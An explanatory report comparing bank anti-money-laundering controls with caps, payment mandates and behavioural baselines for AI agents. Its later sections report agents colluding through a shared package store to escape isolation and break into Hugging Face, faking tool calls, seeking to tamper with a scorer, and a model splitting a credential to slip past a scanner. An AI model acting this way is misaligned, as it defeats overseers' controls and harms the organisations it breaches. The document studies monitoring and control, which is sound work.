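| An honest café deposits €60,000 every month | No effect | Fires until staff record the reason | Does not fire |
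| A launderer deposits €23,000 every month from the start | No effect | Does not fire | Does not fire |

The cap is most useful when the alerts work but nobody reads them, as at Santander. It has to be well above the alert thresholds, because refusing a café's legitimate deposits does more harm than reviewing them. Some large cafés will still need an exception. The bank should set a higher maximum for each of them rather than remove the cap, and someone other than the customer's relationship manager should approve it. Otherwise the exception can grow with the customer's deposits, as a customer-specific baseline does.

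None of the three rules catches the launderer in the last row. His €23,000 is high for a café but below the peer threshold, and it never changes. The bank would again need evidence from outside the account to find him.

Extra rules also produce extra alerts. If the peer and personal alerts each flag 1% of 1,700 honest cafés in a month, investigators could have up to 34 cafés to review instead of 17. A bank that could review only 17 would have to raise both thresholds and would then miss some of the cases that each alert catches in the table.

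The rules also need separate sources of data if one is to catch what another misses. Software at NatWest recorded much of Fowler Oldfield's cash as cheques, so a cap, a peer alert and a personal alert would all have undercounted the cash if they had relied on that software.

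## How are autonomous AI agents limited and profiled today?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web search or a payment form, in a loop to finish a task. The model picks a tool, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next step. An agent that buys office supplies might check what is running low, compare two suppliers, fill a basket and pay. A deployment is one agent that one operator has set up for one job, with its own tools and permissions, so two companies' purchasing agents are two deployments even if they use the same model.

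An operator can limit an AI agent with caps, or compare its activity with a behavioural baseline, a record of what the agent normally does. Payment companies already build caps into products and specifications for agents. The baselines described below come from research papers.

### Caps on an agent's work

The common caps limit different things. The figures in this table are only illustrations for a purchasing agent.

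| Cap | What it blocks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed tools | Any tool not on a list | The agent can search and pay but cannot send email |
| Spending limit | A payment, or a total, above an amount | £2,000 per purchase |
| Call-rate limit | Too many tool calls in a period | 60 calls a minute |
| Token or time budget | A run that processes too much text or lasts too long | 200,000 tokens or 30 minutes |
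| Required approval | An action, until a person agrees to it | Any purchase above £500 |

Tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, largely determine what a run costs. A token budget therefore limits the bill for an agent stuck in a loop, but it doesn't stop an agent that buys the wrong thing after using only a few tokens.

Operators can combine these caps. The *Agent Governance Protocol* from BIAN, a network that develops software standards for banks, gives the example of a purchasing agent that may create baskets and make payments, but only for office supplies and only up to £2,000. The agent needs a person's approval above £500, and its authority expires after 24 hours.

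According to BIAN's *Integration Guide*, software checks that the agent's authority is valid, then checks the category and amount, then applies any other rules and asks for approval if they require it. The software completes these steps before issuing a record that the agent must attach to the payment. The £2,000 limit appears to apply to each purchase, so an agent could place ten £400 orders, totalling £4,000, without anyone approving them. To cap total spending, an operator needs another limit that covers a set period.

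According to its documentation, the payment service Dakota lets an operator cap the amount and number of payments an agent makes in a period, both to each payee and overall. An agent with a cap of 5,000 per payee and 10,000 overall could pay three suppliers 3,000 each, but a fourth payment of 3,000 would fail. Dakota advises checking what remains before scheduling a payment, because otherwise the operator may learn of the problem only on the due date, when the supplier goes unpaid.

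Raising a limit is also risky. Dakota explains that an operator used to have to cancel the old limit and create a new one, which reset the spending count to zero. An agent that had spent 9,000 of a monthly 10,000 and then got a new limit of 20,000 could have spent 29,000 that month. Now the count carries over, so the agent would have 11,000 left. Dakota also keeps the old version of the limit on file, whereas bunq effectively replaced the flower trader's original figure.

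A cap can also stop useful work. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) describes a rule meant to end any run of 12 or more steps, on the assumption that long runs were going wrong. Deng, an independent researcher, switched it off after finding that 97.4% of tasks longer than 15 steps had succeeded, compared with 92.5% of all tasks.

### Limits that a user signs in advance

Payments need more than the operator's own caps, because the shop and the card company also have to know what the user allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, handles this with signed digital documents called mandates. If the user is present, they approve the final purchase themselves. If not, the process has five steps, according to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*:

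1. The agent drafts the limits, and a screen that no language model controls shows them to the user for approval. The signed result is an "open" mandate.
2. The agent shops and fills a basket, and the shop signs a description of what is in it.
3. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that one purchase, using its own digital key.
4. The shop checks the basket against the user's limits on what to buy. The provider of the payment details, and the card network if there is one, check the payment against the limits on spending.
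5. If everything matches, the payment goes through. If not, the agent receives a rejection that gives the error.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the limits on spending. The main ones are:

| Limit | What the user can set |
|---|---|
| Amount range | The smallest and largest single payment |
| Budget | The most the agent can spend in total |
| Recurrence | How often the agent can pay, such as monthly, and how many times |
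| Payees | A list of allowed shops |
| Payment instruments | A list of allowed cards or accounts |
| Dates | The earliest and latest day for the payment |

The specification's example uses only a few of these limits. The user lets the agent pay one named shop up to $200 within one hour, and the agent pays $199. The protocol recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

These caps are not uniform, because each user writes them for a particular task. They resemble the declared expectations that a bank collects from a new customer, but a declared expectation at Santander had no effect on payments, whereas a payment must match its mandate before the money moves. AP2 treats any agent in the process as a potential attacker, so it requires ordinary, predictable code to do the checking, even where a company uses a language model for other work. An agent therefore cannot get past a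 limit by arguing, which is how the flower trader got past bunq's analyst.

A budget is harder to enforce than a limit on one payment. AP2 defines the test as:

requested amount + total of earlier payments ≤ budget

Enforcing an overall budget requires a running total of payments. If a user allows an agent up to $200 per payment and $1,000 overall, a sixth $200 payment should fail, but software that checks each payment separately would let it through. According to its documentation, Farigate's checking gate for agent payments records AP2 budgets and recurrence limits but does not yet enforce them, so an agent checked only by that gate could exceed its budget.

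The companies involved also have to read amounts in the same unit. AP2 defines both payment amounts and the maximum of an amount range in cents, so 27999 means $279.99. Yet its example of a range has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company wrote a limit of 20000 in cents and another read it as dollars, a $200 limit would become $20,000.

Mastercard developed a related scheme with Google, called Verifiable Intent, which records what the user authorised. A draft by an individual contributor to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, lists its limits, which are much like AP2's: allowed shops and items, payees, amount ranges, budgets and recurrence. According to the project's own summary, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, software checks the amount, payee and shop at the time of payment, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are only recorded for information.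 If a user asks for black running shoes in size 42 for under €120, these checks could stop a €150 payment but not the purchase of a brown pair within budget.

In November 2026, Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, a wallet for AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). Verifying an agent lets a shop know whom it is dealing with, but doesn't limit what the agent may buy.

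Banks would also benefit from seeing the user's limits. Card issuers, networks and shops do not routinely share what a consumer told an agent to do. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, is working on a framework that would give them this information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). An issuer could then compare a payment with the user's instructions as well as with the card's history. A first payment of $900 to an unfamiliar airline looks odd after a history of grocery purchases, but not if the user had asked the agent for a flight at up to $1,000.

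All this is still provisional. EMVCo released its framework as a draft for comment. AP2 version 0.2, which added purchases made while the user is absent, is a pre-release, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for sign-in standards, is now developing both AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group responsible, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), so the two card networks may end up with common rules.

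### Building a baseline from an agent's own runs

A user can only set limits on things they think of in advance. A baseline can also catch behaviour that nobody wrote a rule about, provided that it differs from the agent's usual behaviour. Building one takes four steps:

1. **Record.** A gateway, which is a program between the agent and its tools, logs each call: which tool, with what arguments (the details the agent supplies, such as a supplier's name), what came back, and when.
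2. **Select.** The operator picks runs that somebody has good reason to think were normal.
3. **Profile.** Software works out which tools the agent uses and in what order, which arguments go together, how many calls a run takes, how much data or money it moves and how long it lasts.
4. **Score.** The software compares each new run with the profile and flags those that differ too much.

The scores that banks apply to deposits can also be applied to numbers such as an agent's calls per run. If an agent averages nine calls with a standard deviation of two, a run with 30 calls scores +10.5. The order of calls and their arguments are harder to score because they are not numbers.

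*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for those two parts. One example is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up a list of symptom keywords, uses a tool to find which departments fit the patient's symptoms, and fetches a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may visit them in either order.

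TraceAegis gives each tool a level according to where it appears in past runs. Tools that appear in either order share a level, whereas a simple list of past sequences would treat the two orders as different behaviours. In a medical case, the software splits a run into two shorter paths, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry. A language model then turns each path into a rule and merges similar rules. For example, if knee pain led to orthopaedics in one run and arm pain did so in another, the merged rule accepts both.

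The software checks a new run in two stages, first for the order of the agent's steps and then for their content. A run fails the first check if, for example, the agent asked for a department before looking up the symptoms. A language model does the second check, which would fail a run that followed the usual order but sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. The system does not profile volumes or timing, so an operator would have to add those.

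New runs can add relationships between tools to this profile but never remove any. This suits an agent whose job stays the same, but if the job changes, the profile will keep accepting the old behaviour until the operator rebuilds it. It will also keep accepting behaviour from any faulty run included among the normal ones, so the operator should review the runs before using them.

### How well TraceAegis worked

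The researchers, from the National University of Singapore and the Chinese company Ant Group, tested TraceAegis on the hospital agent and one that handles purchase requests for a carmaker. They generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones for each agent. Half of the abnormal runs contained a sequence the agent had not used before, and the other half followed a familiar sequence with the wrong content.

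They did not report a false positive rate, but their other figures fit a test on 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each agent, which makes it possible to work one out. The results depended heavily on which language model did the checking:

| Agent | Checking model | Abnormal runs caught | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 3% |
| Hospital | GPT-OSS-120B | 97% | 8% |
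| Hospital | Gemma-3-27B | 93% | 36% |
| Purchasing | DeepSeek-V3 | 93% | 7% |
| Purchasing | GPT-OSS-120B | 93% | 6% |
| Purchasing | Gemma-3-27B | 71% | 22% |

The TraceAegis profile helped. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 caught 78% of the abnormal hospital runs and flagged 5% of the normal ones. For the purchasing agent, it caught 76% of the abnormal runs and flagged 4% of the normal ones without the profile, and adding the profile raised both rates. With the profile, it caught all 150 of the purchasing agent's runs with unfamiliar sequences, but only 130 of the 150 with a familiar sequence and the wrong content.

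As in banking, even low false positive rates would produce many false alerts in practice, because real agents should rarely misbehave, whereas half of the test runs were abnormal. If a hospital agent did 1,000 runs a day and one was abnormal, a system with DeepSeek-V3's false positive rate of about 3.3% would flag about 33 normal runs a day, and about 97% of its alerts would be false. The normal test runs also came from requests the researchers wrote, and real patients probably describe their symptoms in more varied ways.

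The researchers also tested TraceAegis inside a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. It caught 132 of the 140 abnormal sequences that a team had planted. This is better evidence that the method works outside a simulation, but the paper does not report how many of the company's normal runs TraceAegis flagged by mistake.

### TrajAD learns from faults instead

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that learns what faults look like across many kinds of task, instead of what one agent normally does. Some bank models similarly learn from past cases of laundering.

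The researchers started with successful runs from 13 tasks, including mathematics, programming, web browsing and simulated household chores. They altered a step in the middle of each run and had a language model continue from there as if the mistake had really happened. This produced three kinds of fault: the agent fails at the task, wastes steps, or continues when it should have stopped. Because the researchers had chosen the altered step, they knew where each fault began. People who checked a sample of 500 agreed with the recorded location in 94.5% of cases.

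The finished set had 63,484 runs, half of them faulty. The researchers used 90% to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and the rest to test it. The trained model scored 81.8% on macro-F1, a measure that rises when a detector finds more faults and flags fewer good runs. The same model scored 70.4% without the training. The trained model identified the exact faulty step, and gave roughly the right reason, in 53.8% of cases, while no untrained model they tried did so in more than 9.1%.

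A new deployment with no history could start with a general detector of this kind, as a new bank customer starts with a peer group's average. In another test, researchers left household chores out of a detector's training and then tested it on them. It scored 83.1%, almost the same as a detector trained on them (83.8%), although it was worse at finding the exact step.

However, the detector looks for mistakes, not misuse. An agent that cleans the same pan twice has a fault by this definition, but one that efficiently carries out a harmful instruction may not. The faults were also synthetic, and real agents may fail in ways the researchers did not anticipate. The researchers propose that the detector interrupt an agent and return it to the step before the fault, but they measured only how well it found faults, not whether agents then finished more tasks.

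### What normal agent behaviour looks like

Peer groups for agents would need data on how agents normally behave. Deng's paper has some, from 347 runs of one agent system over eight days in spring 2026. The system, DunCrew, is apparently Deng's own and did jobs such as programming, web searches and writing documents.

Deng labelled every step as exploring (such as reading a file), executing (such as changing one), planning or verifying. Exploring made up 46.6% of steps, executing 37.5%, planning 12.6% and verifying only 3.3%. Deng then counted how often each kind of step followed another. For example, after executing, the agent executed again 68% of the time and verified its work 2.1% of the time. A table of these percentages is a simple baseline because it gives the probability of each next step. An unusual run is one made up of improbable steps.

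Deng used the same labels on 2,000 public runs of SWE-agent, a programming agent that had tried to fix software bugs. The two agents behaved very differently:

| Measure | DunCrew | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that succeeded | 92.5% | 16.9% |
| Average steps when successful | 8.8 | 16.0 |
| Average steps when unsuccessful | 7.1 | 30.1 |
| Executing steps followed by verifying | 2.1% | 54.2% in successful runs, 28.1% in others |

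A run of 30 steps would be a warning sign for SWE-agent but not for DunCrew, whose long runs usually succeeded. An operator who put both agents in one peer group would have the same problem as a bank that groups corner shops with supermarkets. Peer groups should probably reflect each agent's job, tools and model. Among the SWE-agent runs, the largest model spent 26.1% of its steps verifying, compared with 17.0% for two smaller ones. The largest model had only 40 runs, but the difference suggests that a baseline could become outdated when an operator switches models.

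Deng also used the findings to steer the agent. When a run matched a warning pattern, such as 12 exploring steps in a row, software added a message telling the model to change its approach. This is weaker than a cap, since the model can ignore the message. Success rose from 88.1% of 101 runs to 94.3% of 246, and the average run used 44% fewer tokens. But Deng compared earlier runs with later ones instead of assigning runs at random, so the later tasks may have been easier. The change in success also rests on few failures, 12 before and 14 after.

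The paper's figures are also not always consistent. It reports an average of 8.7 steps across all 347 runs, but also 22.2 steps before the change and 14.0 after, which would average about 16.4. The two sets may count steps differently, but the paper does not explain the difference, so an operator could not safely take a normal run length from it.

A single deployment also takes a long time to produce enough data. Deng's four labels allow 64 possible three-step sequences and 256 four-step sequences. Deng estimates that a person who gives an agent about ten tasks a day would need roughly a year of runs to study the four-step sequences reliably, and proposes pooling data from many users instead.

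## Do baselines for each deployment suit agents better than universal caps?

A company that runs 50 agents could give them all the same cap in an afternoon. Profiling each deployment takes longer, and someone then has to act on the alerts. Nobody appears to have tried both methods on the same agents, or on the same bank customers, and counted what each one caught. Some parts of the comparison can use data from agents, while others rely only on the similarity between agents and bank customers.

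### Why an agent may need its own baseline

Deployments seem to differ at least as much as customers do, judging by Deng's two agents. A refund agent might make hundreds of small payments a day while a purchasing agent on the same model makes three large ones. A cap high enough for the purchasing agent hardly restricts the refund agent, as with the shop and the student. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from the accountancy body ICAEW, describes agents that went wrong without "proper, tailored guardrails", but these anecdotes cannot show that tailored guardrails would have worked.

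An operator can also know more about an agent than a bank knows about a customer. It can log every tool call, and it usually holds the records behind the call. If an agent refunds $80, the operator can look up what the customer paid, whereas a bank that receives a café's cash cannot see what the café sold. Data also builds up faster. An agent that issues 400 refunds a day produces 2,800 examples in its first week, while a bank gets 12 monthly totals from a customer in a year. But one week provides only seven daily totals and doesn't show seasonal changes, such as those around Christmas.

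The operator can state what the agent is for and, unlike a launderer, has no reason to lie about it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find AI agents that employees run without permission, shows why the statement matters. In one test, an agent and an ordinary program ran the same script and connected to the internet in the same pattern, but to different services. Rules based only on behaviour either flagged both or missed the agent. The paper argues that whether a tool is authorised is "a property of identity and policy, not of behaviour". Similarly, a $400 refund looks the same whether the customer returned a television or nothing, so the operator needs the order and the refund policy to tell the two apart.

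Fixed rules can also raise many false alarms. *StepShield* (2026) tested ways to catch misbehaving agents and found that rules matching fixed patterns flagged 78% of legitimate runs, while a language model that judged what each run was doing flagged 5.6%. This evidence comes from agents, but it supports judging actions in context more than it supports profiling, because the model did not compare runs with an agent's usual behavior.

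### Why a cap may still come first

A cap works from an agent's first minute, when the agent has no history to build a baseline from. An operator can create some of that history by running last month's requests through the new agent before it goes live, which a bank cannot do with a new customer. However, this test only shows how the agent handles requests like the old ones.

Agents also act quickly. Banks can wait until after most payments are made to check them. But a malfunctioning agent that issued ten refunds a second could issue a month's worth, 12,000, in 20 minutes. An alert that waited in a queue, as Santander's did for four months, would come too late to stop them.

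OpenAI has adopted something close to a universal cap for its own research. According to its August 2026 technical report, published after a security incident, it now bars all high-risk or untrusted research workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another system, except for a controlled service that holds copies of web pages. A ban that applies regardless of an agent's normal behavior suits actions that no agent in the group should ever take, because there is no legitimate amount to estimate. Refunds are different because a company wants its agents to issue some.

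The number of agents also matters. A company that caps each of its 50 agents at $50,000 a day could still lose $2.5 million in a day. If it could not bear that loss, it needs a second cap on the combined total.

### A refund agent with three faults

Suppose a shop's agent issues about 400 refunds a day averaging $25, or $10,000 in total. The company has three controls:

- **Universal cap:** no agent can pay out more than $50,000 a day.
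- **Personal baseline:** an alert tells staff when the agent pays out more than 1.5 times its average day over the previous six weeks, which is $15,000 at first.
- **Approval:** a person has to agree to any single refund above $500.

In the first fault, the agent gets stuck in a loop one morning and repeats the same $25 refund every second. The baseline alert fires after ten minutes, when the agent has paid out $15,000. The cap stops the agent after 33 minutes and $50,000. If staff take half an hour to respond to the alert, the cap stops the agent first. The approval rule isn't triggered, because each refund is only $25.

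An hourly baseline would trigger an alert faster. The agent normally issues about 17 refunds an hour, so an alert set at 50 would fire within a minute, after $1,250 in refunds. To benefit from that speed, the company would have to let the alert pause the agent automatically, which would turn the baseline into a cap set for one deployment.

In the second fault, the average refund grows by 10% a week, perhaps because the agent adds goodwill payments and uses its own recent cases as a guide. The baseline alert never fires because the average it uses rises too, as it did for the café whose deposits grew by 10% a month. The cap starts to block refunds in week 17, when the average refund is about $126. By then the agent has paid out about $1.65 million more than it would have at the original average. If the company had also kept the opening baseline and flagged any day above $15,000, it would have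 had an alert in week 5, after about $77,000 in excess refunds. Comparing each refund with the price on the order could catch the problem even sooner.

The third fault is a single irreversible payment of $40,000, which could happen if the agent read 40,000 cents ($400) as dollars. On an average day the cap lets the payment through, because even after $10,000 of ordinary refunds the total only reaches $50,000. The baseline alert fires immediately but too late to stop the payment, so only the approval rule prevents it.

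| Fault | Universal cap of $50,000 a day | Alert at 1.5 times the recent average | Approval above $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats a $25 refund every second | Stops it after 33 minutes | Fires after 10 minutes | No effect |
| The average refund grows by 10% a week | Blocks the excess from week 17 | Never fires | No effect |
| One irreversible payment of $40,000 | Usually no effect | Fires too late | Stops it |

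Faults like these do occur, although the accounts are short. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, relays an IBM executive's story of a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself. It also describes a drinks company whose AI system did not recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, leaving hundreds of thousands of surplus units.

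The company could use the baseline to set a tighter cap of, say, $15,000 a day for this agent. That would stop the loop after ten minutes and block the $40,000 payment. But if a product recall brought in 1,600 refund requests worth $40,000 in a day, the universal cap would let the agent pay them all, while the tighter one would leave 1,000 customers waiting. Somebody at the company has to know about the recall and raise the cap for that week. Afterwards the company should leave the recall out of the baseline, because seven days at $40,000 would lift the six-week average to $15,000 and the alert to $22,500.

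A sensible arrangement for this agent is a tighter cap based on its own record, approval for large refunds, an alert based on the opening figure, and the universal cap in case staff set the tighter one badly. The arithmetic holds under the stated assumptions, but the advice to combine these controls comes from banking, and no trial on agents supports it yet.

### A model update reaches every copy

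A bank's customers rarely all change their behavior on the same day, except in something like a lockdown. Many agent deployments can change at once because they run on the same model, which the operator or supplier may replace overnight.

Changing the model can greatly change how an agent behaves. The company Vals AI gave six assistants, each on a different model, the same instruction to recover £350 for a cancelled train after the deadline for claims had passed. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* reports that Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, while Opus 5.5 sent eight in twelve weeks. An operator who switched from one to the other would need a new baseline. Vals AI ran each model only once. The models also come from different companies, so a routine update would probably change less. Counting messages would not have revealed one of the worst faults,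 since Fable 5.1 told five organisations about the passenger's sick mother.

A smaller change can go undetected by every agent's baseline. Suppose a company has 50 refund agents like the one above, and an update raises the amount each one refunds by 20%. Each agent's daily total rises from $10,000 to $12,000, which is below the $15,000 alert, but the company pays out an extra $100,000 a day. Comparing the agents with one another doesn't reveal the increase either, because it is the same for all of them.

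The company can detect this by pooling its agents. If each agent's daily total normally has a standard deviation of $1,500, a $2,000 rise in one agent's total is only 1.3 standard deviations. The average of 50 agents has a standard deviation of 1,500 ÷ √50, or about $212, provided their ordinary ups and downs are unrelated. A $2,000 rise in that average is 9.4 standard deviations. An operator also has an advantage over a bank because it can usually find out when the model changed and compare the days before and after.

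Peers are a weaker standard for agents than for customers even when nothing has changed. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small model bet on which of two answers to a question was right. They measured how often the copies were wrong together as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The number of independent forecasters that a group is worth is:

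effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With ten copies and a correlation of 0.70, this is 10 ÷ 7.3, or about 1.4. Adding copies hardly helps, because 1,000 would also give about 1.4. Pairs of different models had a correlation of 0.40, which gives about 2.2 for a group of ten. The researchers traced much of the effect to the training stage in which a model learns which answers people prefer. In one family of models, that stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

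Ten copies of one agent may therefore be little better as a standard than a single copy. Using agents from several suppliers should help, but perhaps not much. According to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more than 350 models gave the same wrong answer roughly 60% of the time when they were wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since an event that surprises everyone makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Counting suppliers can also overstate how varied a group of models is, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026).

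Most of these results concern answers to questions and may not hold for payments. Programming is closer to what agents do at work. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) had coding agents write many versions of the same program in three languages. The researchers could compare failures for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and in 81 pairs both programs failed exactly the same tests.

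Customers do not normally share a flaw in this way. One unusual input can also affect every agent on the same model at once, and their agreement can make the result look reliable, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out. If the agents pass work to one another, a mistake can spread. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a study of agents that planned, carried out and criticised work in turn. In that study, a bad initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected few earlier errors.

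### When hundreds of agents act together

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could build working attacks on software. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and some exploited flaws in the store to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI models, and OpenAI gave them access to its records.

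A baseline for each agent would have been based on little data, because each agent had started afresh on one task and had no history. Earlier runs were a doubtful standard, because agents had been leaving messages in the store since May, and a profile built from those runs would have included this as normal behavior.

The result of a peer comparison would have depended on which agents were in the group. At the height of the attack, 533 agents were active on the message board and over 90% of them quickly joined in, so the agents that held back were unusual within that group. About 95% of the agents involved were also copies of one research model. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so a comparison with the whole set might have picked out the 1,200 if the profile recorded how agents used the store.

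The agents' combined traffic was easier to notice than any one agent's share. On average, each agent sent about 58 messages and files over five days, which might not look alarming, yet their combined traffic had put the store out of action in an earlier wave on 4 July. A baseline for the store could therefore reveal activity that a baseline for each agent would miss. A record of which agents dealt with each other could also reveal it, much as a bank finds ten students who all send money to the same person. One agent acted as a coordinator, and 9 of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with it.

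OpenAI did receive alerts. On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After the outage, OpenAI took the store offline, replaced it and resumed the tests on 7 July, but incident leaders did not grasp the importance of the messages. OpenAI detected the later activity only on 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. Santander also received a valid alert but failed to respond to it effectively.

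The uniform limit also failed. OpenAI had intended to keep all these agents off the internet, but they got around the restriction through previously unknown flaws. Unlike a bank customer, a capable agent might be able to rewrite the software that enforces its limits, so an operator has to run that software where the agent cannot reach it.

A cap on how long agents could work might have helped. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the message board, and that 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 22% that no model had ever solved. Stopping agents that were making no progress would probably have removed many of the participants, though it would also have ended some long runs that were about to succeed.

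The incident also weakens the claim that operators have a full record of what agents do. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked tool calls, in which the record showed one command while the system ran another. These were small tests, and the preparations were visible in the transcripts. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors ultimately receive. An operator can reduce the risk by recording calls at a gateway outside the agent's control.

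All this evidence comes from agents, but from one extreme case. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, and many of the tasks were impossible. In preliminary tests, the agents' tendency to break into systems fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI restored the instructions and software that customers get. A shop's refund agents are unlikely to organise themselves like this.

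### Reading the whole sequence of actions

Actions that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives two examples from a model the company built to work for long periods. In the first, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its closed environment and posted the results on GitHub.

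In the second, a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them later, so the whole credential never passed through the scanner. This is very close to structuring, and a refund agent could similarly get past the $500 approval rule by issuing 100 refunds of $400 to one customer.

OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole series of actions for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether the model may continue. OpenAI then let a limited group of staff use the model again, partly to learn how it behaved.

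The monitor compares the model's actions with what the user asked for and what the rules allow, whereas a bank's standard score compares a customer's transactions with past activity. The monitor's approach is more like checking the flower trader's payments against the suppliers its director had named. It can therefore work on a new deployment with no history, as long as the user's instructions are clear.

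There is little evidence that it works. OpenAI replayed a small number of cases in which the model had misbehaved and reported, without giving numbers, that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones. One action it classed as minor was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, had it not timed out. Replays are also an imperfect test, because the model may not behave the same way twice. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and is still trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but it gives no false positive rate.

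After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to its research, with staff on call around the clock. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is far faster than any bank responds, but an agent stuck in a loop issuing a $25 refund every second would still pay out $45,000 in the first half hour. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have warned it more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it reached that conclusion in hindsight and assumes that staff would have acted.

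### Agents that make mistakes and agents that adapt

The three faults in the refund example are mistakes. More can be expected, because research reported in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging* (Kahn, 2026) found that agents' reliability is improving more slowly than their abilities. An agent that makes a mistake is not trying to stay below a threshold, so a baseline has a fair chance of catching it. Such an agent resembles an honest bank customer who has typed an extra zero.

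An agent that changes its behaviour in response to the monitor would be more like a launderer, and there is some evidence that agents can do this. OpenAI concluded that its long-running model could learn the blind spots of an approval system. In the Hugging Face incident, agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and at least 20% of the agents the investigators studied showed clear interest in tampering with the transcripts. The agents wanted to get past the scorer, and the investigators found no sign that they were trying to deceive people. In the train refund test, Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised it was being tested, so a baseline recorded during testing may not describe how an agent behaves afterwards.

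Such agents could find a threshold more easily than launderers, who risk losing an account with each attempt. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were willing to fail their own tasks to gather information for the others, and they shared the results within hours. An agent that learned an alert threshold could stay below it or gradually raise its own baseline. A cap would limit the loss even if the agent knew the amount. No experiment has compared caps and baselines against agents that adapt in this way, so the argument relies on the banking cases and the attacks that Kloft and Laskov analysed.

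The choice of monitor also matters more in this case. Controls protect a system only if they fail independently, and a model that acts as a judge tends to favour models like itself, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026). Similarly, when Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to help read the transcripts, it often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. An operator could check amounts with ordinary code, review sequences of actions with a model from a different supplier, and have a person read a random sample of the runs that neither flagged.
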